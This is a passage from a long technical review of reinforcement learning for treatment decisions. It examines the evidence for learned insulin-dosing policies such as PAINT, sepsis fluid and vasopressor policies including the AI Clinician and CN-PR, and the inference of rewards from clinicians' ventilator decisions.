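| 300 | 30 |

A glucose reading of 70 counts as more dangerous than one of 250, even though it is closer to the ideal of 140, because low glucose can do harm much sooner.

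The researchers used the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal tests when companies develop glucose controllers. They simulated an adult, an adolescent and a child, each of median weight for their group. For each virtual patient, they generated 100,000 samples, or about six months of records. They used formulas to label 10,000 of these, or about three weeks of records. For example, the formula for time in range gave 1 when glucose was between 70 and 180 and 0 otherwise. They repeated the training three times and tested each policy over ten-day periods.

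The records came from a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which also served as the benchmark. Many commercial pumps use this type of controller. It sets the dose from the current distance between glucose and a target, that distance accumulated over time, and how fast glucose is changing. A user adapts it by changing the target. The researchers added random variation to its settings and doses to imitate real use.

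In one experiment, both controllers had the same glucose targets. PAINT's average glucose came within 5 mg/dL of the PID controller's every time. The table shows the risk (lower is better).

| Target (mg/dL) | PID controller | PAINT | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34,490 | 33,420 | −3% |
| 120 | 28,430 | 22,800 | −20% |
| 140 | 23,320 | 17,560 | −25% |
| None given | 20,730 | 20,680 | 0% |
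| 160 | 18,100 | 18,750 | +4% |
| 180 | 25,220 | 22,854 | −9% |
| 200 | 35,940 | 34,190 | −5% |
| Mean | 26,700 | 24,320 | −9% |

PAINT did worse at 160 mg/dL, the target at which the PID controller was safest.

### Where the 15% comes from

The paper's summary says that PAINT reduced risk by 15% compared with a commercial benchmark. That figure doesn't match the targets, for which the reduction in mean risk is 9%. It does match a second experiment, in which both controllers pursued three common goals:

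| Goal | PID controller | PAINT | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time in range | 34,489 | 24,180 | −30% |
| Less time below 70 mg/dL | 23,320 | 23,420 | +0.4% |
| Less variable glucose | 25,220 | 21,480 | −15% |

Emerson and colleagues do not show their calculation, but the three changes average 15%. PAINT also came closer to each goal than the PID controller did.

Most of the reduction comes from the first row, where the benchmark was at its most aggressive. For each goal, the researchers picked the PID target that served it best while keeping the risk within 35,000. The PID scores in this table match those for targets of 100, 140 and 180 in the previous one. The experiment supports the claim that PAINT can pursue a goal with less risk than a PID controller can, but the PID controller with no target given had a risk of 20,730, which is lower than PAINT's in all three rows.

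The labelling method also affected the risk. PAINT's risk score of 24,180 in the first row matches the one the paper reports for a formula that rewarded more insulin. That formula raised time in range by 6.4%. A formula that rewarded glucose close to 125 mg/dL raised it by 3.8%, with a much lower risk score of 17,560. For each of the other two goals, the riskiest of three formulas also rewarded a dose or a slow change in glucose rather than a good glucose level. If real patients label the way the formulas do, they will usually do better to mark the results they want and leave the doses to the policy.

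### Meals and false readings

In two further tests, the labels contained advice on dosing. One test concerned patients who eat at regular times. A formula rewarded high doses in the two hours before a meal usually began, so that the insulin would be active when the carbohydrates arrived. Time in range after meals rose from 33.2% to 44.2% after training on these labels, and risk fell from 25,470 to 21,510.

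However, the policy did not follow the advice to give more insulin before meals. It gave more after them, raising the highest background rate from 0.026 to 0.046 units a minute. Emerson and colleagues suggest that the records caused this. The PID controller's doses had varied half as much before meals as after them, so the data contained little evidence about the effect of a larger early dose. The simulated patients still benefited, but a real patient who had asked for early insulin would have received a different treatment.

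The other test concerned *compression lows*, false sudden drops in the glucose reading that can occur when a sleeping person lies on the sensor. Controllers respond by cutting insulin, and real glucose then rises. A formula rewarded higher doses whenever the reading changed by more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes. With this formula, the policy gave about a third more insulin after such a drop (0.032 units a minute, up from 0.024). Over the next eight hours, the coefficient of variation, which measures how much glucose swings around its average, was 31.1%, down from 32.7%. Risk fell by about 5%.

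This formula cannot distinguish a false low from a real one. A real fall of more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes would meet the same condition, and extra insulin would make it worse. A patient who remembers lying on the sensor could label the night correctly, but the policy receives only the readings, meals and doses, which are not enough to reliably distinguish the two.

### Few labels and wrong labels

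With only 1,000 labels, about two days of records, PAINT improved on the policy without human feedback for all three goals. Random noise in the labels reduced its performance only slightly, even when the noise was ten times as large as the labels' normal spread.

The researchers also reversed the sign of some labels to imitate serious mistakes. The policy still performed well when 80% of the labels were reversed, and deteriorated significantly only at 100%. A good reward model cannot explain this. If four labels in five are reversed at random, a state that deserves +1 has an average label of

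0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average, so this model should have learned nearly the opposite of what the patient wanted. The protection must have come from the rest of the method. Emerson and colleagues credit the pessimism of offline reinforcement learning, which keeps a policy close to its data. They add that the three goals resemble what the PID controller was already designed to achieve.

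The same caution would limit a patient who labels correctly but has an unusual goal. In the mealtime test, a policy failed to carry out correct advice because the records lacked examples. A method that withstands 80% wrong labels is safer for careless patients, but it also gives careful patients less influence over their dosing.

### Whether closeness to a safe policy is enough

Emerson and colleagues describe the policy that anchors PAINT as "verifiably safe". The policy is a neural network trained to lower the Magni risk, and they report no proof that its doses stay within any limit. Even if it were safe, the penalty for departing from it would not make every nearby policy safe.

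One reason is that the penalty treats each step separately. Suppose one policy gives 0.01 units a minute more than the safe policy for four hours, while another alternates between 0.01 more and 0.01 less. Both receive the same penalty. The alternating differences cancel out, but the steady excess adds 2.4 units of insulin. Small errors in the same direction are dangerous because insulin from successive doses accumulates.

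A policy that is safe for one patient can also be unsafe for another. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight methods that limit risk during training to train policies that recommend meals and mealtime insulin to simulated people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. For each type of diabetes and age group, they trained on one simulated patient and tested on nine others. Seven methods kept the training patients' glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time but the new patients' glucose in range only 74% to 78% of the time, and the eighth did badly on both groups.

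Kwon and colleagues did not test PAINT, which learns from the patient it will treat and uses a different kind of limit. But a patient's insulin needs rise by 30% to 50% during puberty, according to Jia and Liu, so a policy that is safe for a child at 11 may be wrong at 14. Emerson and colleagues trained and tested on the same three virtual patients, and their tests lasted only ten days.

Kwon and colleagues propose shielding, which checks each dose at the moment of use. A separate model forecasts the patient's glucose for the doses that the policy favours most. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield makes that dose less likely. The limit is 80 instead of 70 to allow for forecast errors. If, in 95% of cases, the forecast is never more than 10 mg/dL too high, a dose that passes the check has at least a 95% chance of keeping glucose at 70 or above over the forecast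 period.

The shield raised time in range by up to 14 percentage points. It helped little when the underlying policy was poor, and for three methods it made glucose more variable in people with type 2 diabetes who did not use a pump. The shield reduces the probability of a risky dose but does not eliminate it, and the researchers switch off the forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 because small errors there caused needless corrections. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrates, whatever the model predicts. PAINT has no equivalent rule, although a manufacturer could add one to any policy.

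### Learned dosing in hospital

Reinforcement learning has already set insulin doses for real patients under supervision, but without learning from their preferences. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a system on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. The patients had type 2 diabetes, which meant they still made some insulin but responded to it poorly, and they received injections rather than using a pump.

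The system first learned to forecast how a patient's glucose would respond to a dose, then trained a policy partly on these forecasts. Its loss combined three parts: the reward on recorded treatment, the reward on simulated treatment, and the difference between the policy's doses and the doctors' doses. The third part serves the same purpose as PAINT's penalty, but uses the doctors' doses instead of a safe policy. The system's next-day forecasts were off by 38 mg/dL on average, nearly four times the margin in Kwon's shield, though the shield relies on easier forecasts of about two hours ahead.

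Wang and colleagues used human comparisons to check the policy before the trial. Three specialists compared its plans with those of the treating doctors in 40 cases, without knowing which was which, and preferred the policy's plan 64% of the time. The team also estimated the policy's performance from treatment records, using a method called off-policy evaluation.

Sixteen patients then received the policy's doses for up to five days. A doctor reviewed the doses twice a day and accepted 90.2% of them. Average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL between the first and last 24 hours, and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 70 mg/dL hardly changed, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

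The trial had no control group, and hospital patients on standard meals tend to improve when anyone adjusts their insulin daily. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues estimated that doctors' own adjustments would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L (45 mg/dL), and average glucose fell by the same amount under the policy.

A randomised trial by some of the same researchers provides a fairer comparison. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, assigned 149 patients in three Chinese hospitals to an AI system or to doctors with more than ten years' experience in the field. Time in range was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the doctors. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The interval excluded a loss of more than 6 points, the limit the team had set beforehand,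 so the system counted as no worse than the doctors.

Doctors reviewed every dose in this trial too and accepted 752 of 760. Because they changed only eight, the result depends mostly on the system, but those eight doses could have been the most important ones. The article does not say that the algorithm uses reinforcement learning, so the trial may not have tested the method that Wang and colleagues described.

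Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found only seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing up to July 2026, including Ying's. In one, six adults with type 1 diabetes spent a week with their pumps run by a neural network trained to reproduce an existing controller's doses using a fraction of the memory. In another trial, described in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a neural network kept patients' glucose in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an established controller, and needed one-sixth of the computation. These networks apply proven dosing rules with less memory or computation. PAINT is more ambitious because it tries to find doses that suit the patient better than the recorded ones.

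### Preferences in approved pumps

Approved systems already let patients express preferences through a few settings with fixed limits, and the evidence for these systems is much stronger than for PAINT. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* covers ten randomised trials with 888 children and adolescents. In the trials whose main measure was time in range, automated delivery raised it by 8.7 to 12.4 percentage points.

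The most important setting is the glucose target. On the MiniMed 780G, users can choose 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL, according to *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*. They can also set the time the system assumes insulin stays active to between two and eight hours. With a shorter time, the system counts less insulin as still active, so it corrects high glucose more aggressively. The 780G uses a PID algorithm that also accounts for insulin already delivered. The formula for PAINT's benchmark omits delivered insulin, so outperforming that benchmark does not show that PAINT would outperform the 780G.

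CamAPS FX, an app that controls an insulin pump, offers more choice. Its standard glucose target is 105 mg/dL, but users can select any whole number from 80 to 198 for each half-hour of the day, according to *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*. Someone who exercises every evening could set a higher target for those hours.

The app estimates other quantities without the user's input. It adjusts delivery every 8 to 12 minutes and updates its estimates of the user's sensitivity to insulin and of how long insulin stays active, according to *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*. Users can enter their own figure for the active time, but it changes only the active insulin that the app displays. It doesn't affect the doses the algorithm gives, according to *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports*, a joint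 guideline of the German and Austrian diabetes societies. The designers have thus separated the target, which a patient may choose, from facts about the patient's body. PAINT's drawn line mixes the two, since a patient can use it to ask for a result or to recommend a dose.

Fixed limits affect many users' choices. In *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics*, 61% of people using the Omnipod 5 pump had selected 110 mg/dL, the lowest target it allows. Some of them might have chosen a lower target if they could. PAINT would let such a patient go lower by moving the slider, with a growing penalty, whereas the pump stops at 110 however strongly the patient wants a lower target. A hard limit is cruder, but a regulator can check it without understanding how the algorithm learned.

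The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 places closed-loop systems in class III, its highest risk class. In 2019, the FDA created a category for automated insulin-dosing software and placed it in class II, the middle of three, with special requirements for each product.

Another problem is that if an algorithm changes after approval, patients may use a version that no regulator has examined. A US law of December 2022 lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes, and changes that follow an approved plan need no new application. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a change to a system that keeps learning does not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer specified it before the first assessment.

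A manufacturer could describe CamAPS FX's adaptation in such a plan fairly easily, since the app updates a few quantities within a known algorithm. PAINT would train a new neural network for each patient, and again whenever the patient drew a new line. A regulator could not examine every resulting policy, so it would probably have to approve the training procedure and firm dose limits.

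## Sepsis treatment: preferences drawn from hospital records

People with diabetes can judge their own glucose charts, but people with sepsis are often too ill to judge their treatment, and they may die or recover days after the decisions that mattered. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its judgements from the summaries doctors write when patients leave hospital. Its method, Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR), uses a language model to score each summary and trains a reward function on the scores. Nobody has treated a patient with the resulting policy, so the evidence for it comes from old records. Earlier sepsis research showed that such evidence can be misleading.

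### Fluids and vasopressors every four hours

Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that the organs receive too little blood. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids, which help refill the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage organs, and vasopressors also have risks. Doctors still disagree about how much fluid a patient needs and when to start vasopressors. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls the influence of these treatments on an individual patient's outcome "largely unknowable".

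Researchers usually divide a patient's record into four-hour steps. At each step the policy chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. Level 0 means none, and the other levels each cover about a quarter of the doses doctors gave. The table shows the levels in Tan's data.

| Level | Fluid in four hours (ml) | Vasopressor in four hours (micrograms per kg of body weight) |
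|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | up to 50 | up to 7.2 |
| 2 | 50 to 213 | 7.2 to 17.4 |
| 3 | 213 to 520 | 17.4 to 40.1 |
| 4 | over 520 | over 40.1 |

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) point out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within a single four-hour step. The summary of that step may then show normal pressure together with a vasopressor, and a policy could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

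### The AI Clinician

Jeter and colleagues were criticising the best-known sepsis policy, from Komorowski, Celi and colleagues' 2018 paper *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Komorowski's team used records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions to build and select the policy. They sorted patients' measurements into 750 states and estimated how often each dose led from one state to another. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. On 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, they estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the doctors' treatment at 56.9. Patients whose doses matched the policy's also had the lowest death rate.

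Jeter and colleagues noticed in the same results that a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors did in most of the 500 versions of the model that Komorowski's team had built. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that, for a zero-drug policy, the estimation method discards every patient who received a drug and keeps only the healthiest. They added that this effect could not explain their own policy's score, since that policy recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This answers the charge that their policy had learned to withhold treatment, but they also concede that the method can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors.

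Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the system from its published code and found a different weakness. In one of the 750 states, most of the measurements were close to normal. Doctors most often gave patients in this state 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, after which 148 survived and 13 died. All six patients who received far more fluid along with a vasopressor survived, so the policy recommended that treatment. Even if it were no better than the usual one, all six would survive about 60% of the time. The policy recommended it, for example, for a woman who was recovering well from heart surgery, and the extra fluid could have harmed her lungs.

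Komorowski's team had tried to prevent such choices by excluding doses that doctors rarely gave, and in more than two-thirds of the states, over 5% of patients had received the recommended dose. They called the system "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly.

The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to include short-term results such as normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output can reduce long-term survival. A reward for survival alone avoids that mistake, but it gives the same score to a patient who goes home well and one who leaves on permanent dialysis. CN-PR is meant to produce a more detailed reward without anyone writing it by hand.

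### Judging a policy by other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data recorded under a different one. The usual method, importance sampling, gives each patient a weight:

w = product over all steps of π(a|s) / μ(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would give the recorded dose a in state s, and μ(a|s) is the probability that doctors would. If the new policy is twice as likely as the doctors to give the recorded dose at each of a patient's three steps, that patient's weight is 2³ = 8. If the policy would never give one of the recorded doses, the weight is zero. The estimate of the policy's value is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

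Few patients happen to receive every dose that a new policy recommends. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested a learned sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, and on average only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

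More data would help with that problem, but not with confounding by severity. Doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. Suppose that 1,000 patients either receive a drug or do not, and that the drug halves the risk of death for everyone:

| Patients | Untreated | Deaths among untreated | Treated | Deaths among treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 700 | 70 (10%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
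| Severely ill | 20 | 16 (80%) | 180 | 72 (40%) |
| All | 720 | 86 (12%) | 280 | 77 (28%) |

Under the doctors' care, 163 patients in 1,000 die. Never treating anyone would raise that number to 240. An analyst who sees that only 12% of untreated patients died, but does not know how ill each patient was, wrongly concludes that never treating anyone would save lives.

If the records include severity, importance sampling gives the right answer. Doctors left only one severely ill patient in ten untreated, so each of those 20 patients gets a weight of 10, and the estimate comes to 24%. But two-thirds of the estimated deaths come from these 20 people, so a few chance survivals among them would change the result a lot.

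Real records never contain everything a doctor noticed at the bedside. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a simulated sepsis experiment in which off-policy evaluation overestimated how well a learned policy performed after researchers hid patients' glucose and diabetes status. Analysts also have to estimate the probability that doctors would choose each treatment, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) points out that any error in these estimates carries over into the weights.

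Newer methods have not removed these difficulties. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate doctors' doses. The model proposes eight doses, and a separate network picks the one with the best predicted outcome, a form of best-of-n sampling. They estimated the value of this policy and several others for 500 patients in two ways, one combining importance weights with predictions of the outcome and the other using predictions alone. Every real outcome on their scale lies between −1 and 1.

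| Policy | With importance weights | Predictions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Random doses | −1.50 | 0.40 |
| Policy similar to the AI Clinician | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Pei's policy | 0.88 | 0.69 |

The value of −1.50 is impossible, and for two of the four policies, only one method gives a positive value. Pei's policy scores higher than the doctors under both methods, which is better evidence than either result alone. At a second hospital, however, the estimated advantage was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Pei and colleagues say their figures are not estimates of a treatment's effect or of a change in mortality.

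### A language model reads the discharge summary

Tan and colleagues used 25,370 intensive-care stays at a hospital in Boston. Each record covers up to 72 hours, from a day before the diagnosis of sepsis to two days after it. They gave the narrative parts of each discharge summary to GPT-OSS-120B, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to score the patient's course:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
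| 1 | Death after a sudden decline that better care might have changed |
| 2 | Death after a long or unavoidable decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting damage, or close to death |
| 4 | Partial recovery with significant continuing illness |
| 5 | Good recovery |

The model also scored each summary's relevance from 0 to 1. A summary that clearly describes the patient's blood pressure, fluids and vasopressors gets a high score, and one mostly about an unrelated condition gets a low score.

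A language model thus replaces human raters, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. To check its scores, three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries on the same scale. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Large disagreements lower kappa more than small ones. Kappa was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians. The figures for relevance were lower, at 0.661 and 0.684.

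High agreement is easier to reach on this scale because any reader can see whether the patient died, and that alone separates scores of 1 and 2 from the rest. The test shows that the model scores summaries much as clinicians do, but not that the scores measure the quality of treatment, because the clinicians followed the same definitions as the model.

An example in the paper suggests that the model's scores partly reflect chronic illness as well as how well the sepsis treatment went. A man with low blood pressure needed norepinephrine only briefly. Doctors opened his blocked heart arteries with two stents, and he went home. The model gave him 4 instead of 5, and its output mentioned the limitations of his chronic heart failure. The sepsis treatment had gone about as well as it could, but his heart failure probably lowered his score by a point.

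### From two scores to a reward

The scores become preferences when Tan and colleagues pair patients and count the one with the higher score as preferred. A neural network then learns a reward r(s, a) for every four-hour step, from 48 measurements of the patient's condition and the two dose levels. A patient's return R is the sum of these rewards. For a pair in which patient i has the higher score, the loss is

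w × log(1 + exp(m − (Rᵢ − Rⱼ))).

With w = 1 and m = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Another term proportional to the average squared reward keeps the rewards small.

The weight w is the difference between the scores multiplied by both relevances. Suppose one patient has a score of 5 and a relevance of 0.9, and another has a score of 2 and a relevance of 0.8. Then

w = (5 − 2) × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16.

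If the second patient's score were 4, the weight would be only 0.72, so the pair would affect training a third as much.

The margin also grows with the difference in scores, according to m = m₀ + α × difference. With made-up settings of m₀ = 0 and α = 0.5, the margin for this pair is 1.5. The loss is 3.68 if the two returns are equal, 1.50 if the first patient's return is 1.5 higher, and 0.44 if it is 3 higher. The network therefore has to give a good recovery a much higher return than a death, but a smaller gap is enough between scores of 5 and 4.

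The network must divide the credit for a score among up to 18 steps by finding states and doses that are more common in high-scoring patients.

Tan and colleagues then limited the rewards to between −1 and 1 and trained a policy by conservative Q-learning, a form of offline reinforcement learning. As in PAINT, a network Q predicts the total future reward. To make it pessimistic about untested actions, the method adds a penalty proportional to

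log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action),

where the sum runs over all 25 actions. This lowers high predictions for actions the doctors did not take and supports the prediction for the one they did. The finished policy needs only the measurements, so it can advise on a patient whose discharge summary does not exist yet.

### What the learned reward predicts

The researchers compared their reward with three hand-designed ones. The first depends only on survival. The second also uses lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. The third uses NEWS2, an early-warning score based on vital signs. The table shows rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1, between patients' total reward and several outcomes. A day free of organ support is one on which the patient is alive without vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis.

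| Reward | Days free of organ support | Time until shock ended | Death in hospital | Better discharge destination | Vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.57 | 0.59 | −0.30 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.64 | 0.41 | −0.15 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.63 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| NEWS2 | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.48 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| CN-PR, shuffled scores | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

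CN-PR correlated more strongly with recovery than the hand-written rewards did, but slightly less strongly with death than two of them. Part of its lead comes from the summaries, which include where the patient went after discharge, so the language model effectively had the outcome in the fourth column when it gave the scores. The survival reward's correlation with death in hospital is also puzzling, at only −0.64. The correlation should be perfect if both count the same deaths, because the reward depends only on survival, and Tan and colleagues do not explain the difference.

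For the last row, the researchers shuffled the scores among patients before training, and the correlations almost disappeared. The training procedure alone therefore does not produce the correlations, and the scores must contain information about the patients.

Tan and colleagues also tested the reward on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. They trained a version that used only measurements available in both hospitals, then applied it without further training. Its correlation with days free of organ support rose to 0.74, but the survival-only reward's correlation also rose, to 0.68, so CN-PR's lead on this outcome shrank from 0.10 to 0.06.

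### Better treated or less ill

The two treatment courses in a CN-PR pair come from different patients, who were ill to different degrees when treatment began, whereas two language model replies can be compared on the same prompt. Suppose the patient with a score of 5 is an otherwise healthy 40-year-old with an infection who needs a litre of fluid and goes home. The patient with a score of 2 is an 80-year-old with advanced cancer who arrives in shock, receives vasopressors for days and dies. The second patient may have received better care despite the worse outcome.

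The reward model can distinguish these two in several ways. It could give a higher reward for normal lactate, which is a reasonable sign of health, and the policy would still have to learn which doses achieve it. It could also give a lower reward for vasopressors, because patients who receive them die more often. That would be dangerous, since the policy would then avoid them even where they save lives.

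The model seems to have learned more than a preference for fewer drugs. Tan and colleagues varied the doses while keeping patients' measurements fixed. For patients with little organ failure, the reward fell as the doses rose, but for those with severe organ failure, it was higher for moderate doses than for minimal ones. The result for milder cases could still be due to confounding, because doctors may have given high doses to patients with good measurements when they could see those patients getting worse.

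Shuffling the scores cannot settle this, because it removes their link to how ill the patients were as well as their link to the quality of treatment. Tan and colleagues do not report two controls that would be useful. The first is a reward model trained without the doses. If it predicted the scores equally well, the doses would have added no information beyond the patients' condition. The second is to pair only patients with similar ages, illness severity and chronic conditions, so that differences in treatment explain more of the difference in their scores.

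### Patients whose doctors agreed with the policy

Tan and colleagues argued that the values of policies trained on different rewards are not comparable. So they evaluated the finished policies by measuring how far the doctors' doses were from each policy's advice, instead of using off-policy evaluation. If the policy recommends fluid level 1 and no vasopressor (level 0), and the doctor gives level 4 of both, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. They averaged this distance over each patient's stay and tested whether patients with a greater average did worse, after adjusting for age, chronic illness and several measures of severity at the start. The table shows the change in each outcome when the distance increases by one standard deviation.

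| Reward used to train the policy | Days free of organ support, first week | Hours until shock ended | Log-odds of death | Fluid received per step (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | −0.84 | +7.79 | +0.48 | +61 |
| Survival only | −0.62 | +5.12 | +0.50 | +18 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.64 | +5.35 | +0.50 | +17 |
| NEWS2 | −0.49 | +6.46 | +0.31 | +32 |
| None (random doses) | +0.21 | −4.17 | −0.01 | +15 |

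Patients whose treatment was close to CN-PR's advice recovered faster, and the link between closeness to the advice and death was about as strong as for the survival-only policy. Komorowski and colleagues had offered similar evidence for the AI Clinician, finding the lowest death rate among patients whose doses matched its advice.

Gottesman and colleagues showed in 2018 why this evidence is weak. They plotted death rates against the distance between the doctors' doses and those of three policies: a learned one, a random one and one that never treats. All three curves had the same shape, with the fewest deaths where the doctors agreed with the policy. For vasopressors, the curves were indistinguishable. The distance from a policy that never treats is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive higher doses.

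The distance from CN-PR's advice may likewise largely reflect how much treatment a patient received. Its policy mostly recommends minimal treatment for milder cases, and patients further from its advice received 61 ml more fluid per step, over three times the corresponding difference for the survival-only policy. Two of the outcomes also depend directly on treatment. A period on vasopressors cannot count as free of organ support, and shock counts as over only once the patient has gone 12 hours without vasopressors. A patient who receives more vasopressor than the policy recommends will therefore tend to do worse on both measures, whether or not the drug was the right choice.

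Adjusting for initial severity removes part of this bias. It does not help when a patient arrives in fair condition and deteriorates on the second day, because doctors then respond to the decline by raising the doses and departing from the policy's advice.

The only comparison policy without a reward chose doses at random, and Tan and colleagues describe its associations with outcomes as weak or inconsistent. Yet shock ended about four hours sooner in patients whose treatment was further from the random policy, an effect more than half the size of CN-PR's and in the opposite direction. This is likely because many of the patients furthest from the random policy needed hardly any treatment. Random doses average near the middle of the scale, so a patient who receives no fluid is on average 2 levels away from a random dose, compared with 1.2 for a patient at level 2. Patients on the highest doses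 are just as far away as those on none, which makes the measure harder to interpret. Either way, a random policy is a poor test of whether advising less treatment makes a policy look good.

A constant low-dose policy would be a much better comparison. It could recommend fluid level 1 and no vasopressor for every patient, which would be bad care for a patient in shock. If distance from this policy predicted recovery as well as distance from CN-PR's policy did, the results in the table would not be evidence that CN-PR had learned to treat sepsis. The study did not include this test, which needs only the existing records and no further training. The researchers also retrained the policies on data from Amsterdam and found a similar pattern with mostly smaller effects. This does not replace the test, because doctors there presumably also give more drugs to sicker patients, which would produce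 the same bias.

Tan and colleagues state that their results are associations, not causal effects, and should count as "evidence of clinical alignment rather than policy optimality". As a next step, they propose silent deployment, in which the policy runs on live data but doctors do not see its advice. This could reveal recommendations that doctors consider dangerous. It could not show whether following the policy would have saved more patients, because outcomes would still result from the doctors' decisions.

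## Ventilator settings: learning from what clinicians decide

CN-PR learned about sepsis treatment from doctors' summaries of how patients had fared. Hospital records also contain treatment decisions, in each of which a clinician chose one action over the alternatives. Researchers have tried to use these choices as preferences, without asking anyone to compare treatments. The main difficulty is that the records seldom include the clinician's reasons.

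### What clinicians adjust

A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone, usually through a tube in the windpipe. Clinicians set the size of each breath (the tidal volume), the number of breaths per minute, the share of oxygen in the gas, and the pressure that keeps the lungs partly open between breaths (PEEP). They also choose the sedative dose and decide when to start reducing support so that they can remove the tube (weaning).

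*Transparent decision support for mechanical ventilation using visualization of clinical preferences* (Rees, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) describes the conflicting aims in these decisions as opposing penalties. Smaller breaths protect the lungs by putting less pressure on them, but they let carbon dioxide build up, which makes the blood acidic. For a patient with a predicted body weight of 70 kg, lowering the tidal volume from 8 to 6 ml per kg reduces each breath from 560 to 420 ml. At 16 breaths a minute, the air delivered each minute falls from 9.0 to 6.7 litres, and the clinician would have to set about 21 breaths a minute to restore it. Clinicians also have to give enough oxygen to supply the organs without giving so much that it becomes toxic. Long ventilation can lead to pneumonia and delirium, but a patient weaned too early may need the tube again within days.

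Rees and colleagues describe the Beacon Caresystem, a commercial adviser that gives each harm a penalty and recommends settings that lower the total. Its designers chose the penalties themselves, which is subjective. Recent research on offline reinforcement learning for ventilators also uses hand-written rewards. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) based the reward on ventilator-free days and physiological targets. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the final outcome, a severity score and a measure of pressure on the lungs.

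### Inferring a reward from old decisions

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to 707 intensive-care admissions. In each admission, the patient spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator and received the sedative propofol. Every 10 minutes, the policy chooses whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four sedation levels to use, which gives eight possible actions.

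The researchers took a reward formula with seven parts from earlier work and inferred only the weights. They assumed that clinicians choose action a in state s with probability

P(a | s) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, a′)).

Q is the total future reward after an action if the best actions follow, the sum runs over all eight actions, and α measures how consistently clinicians choose the best one. OpenAI's formula for a rater choosing among four summaries has the same form, so each recorded decision counts as a preference for one action over the other seven.

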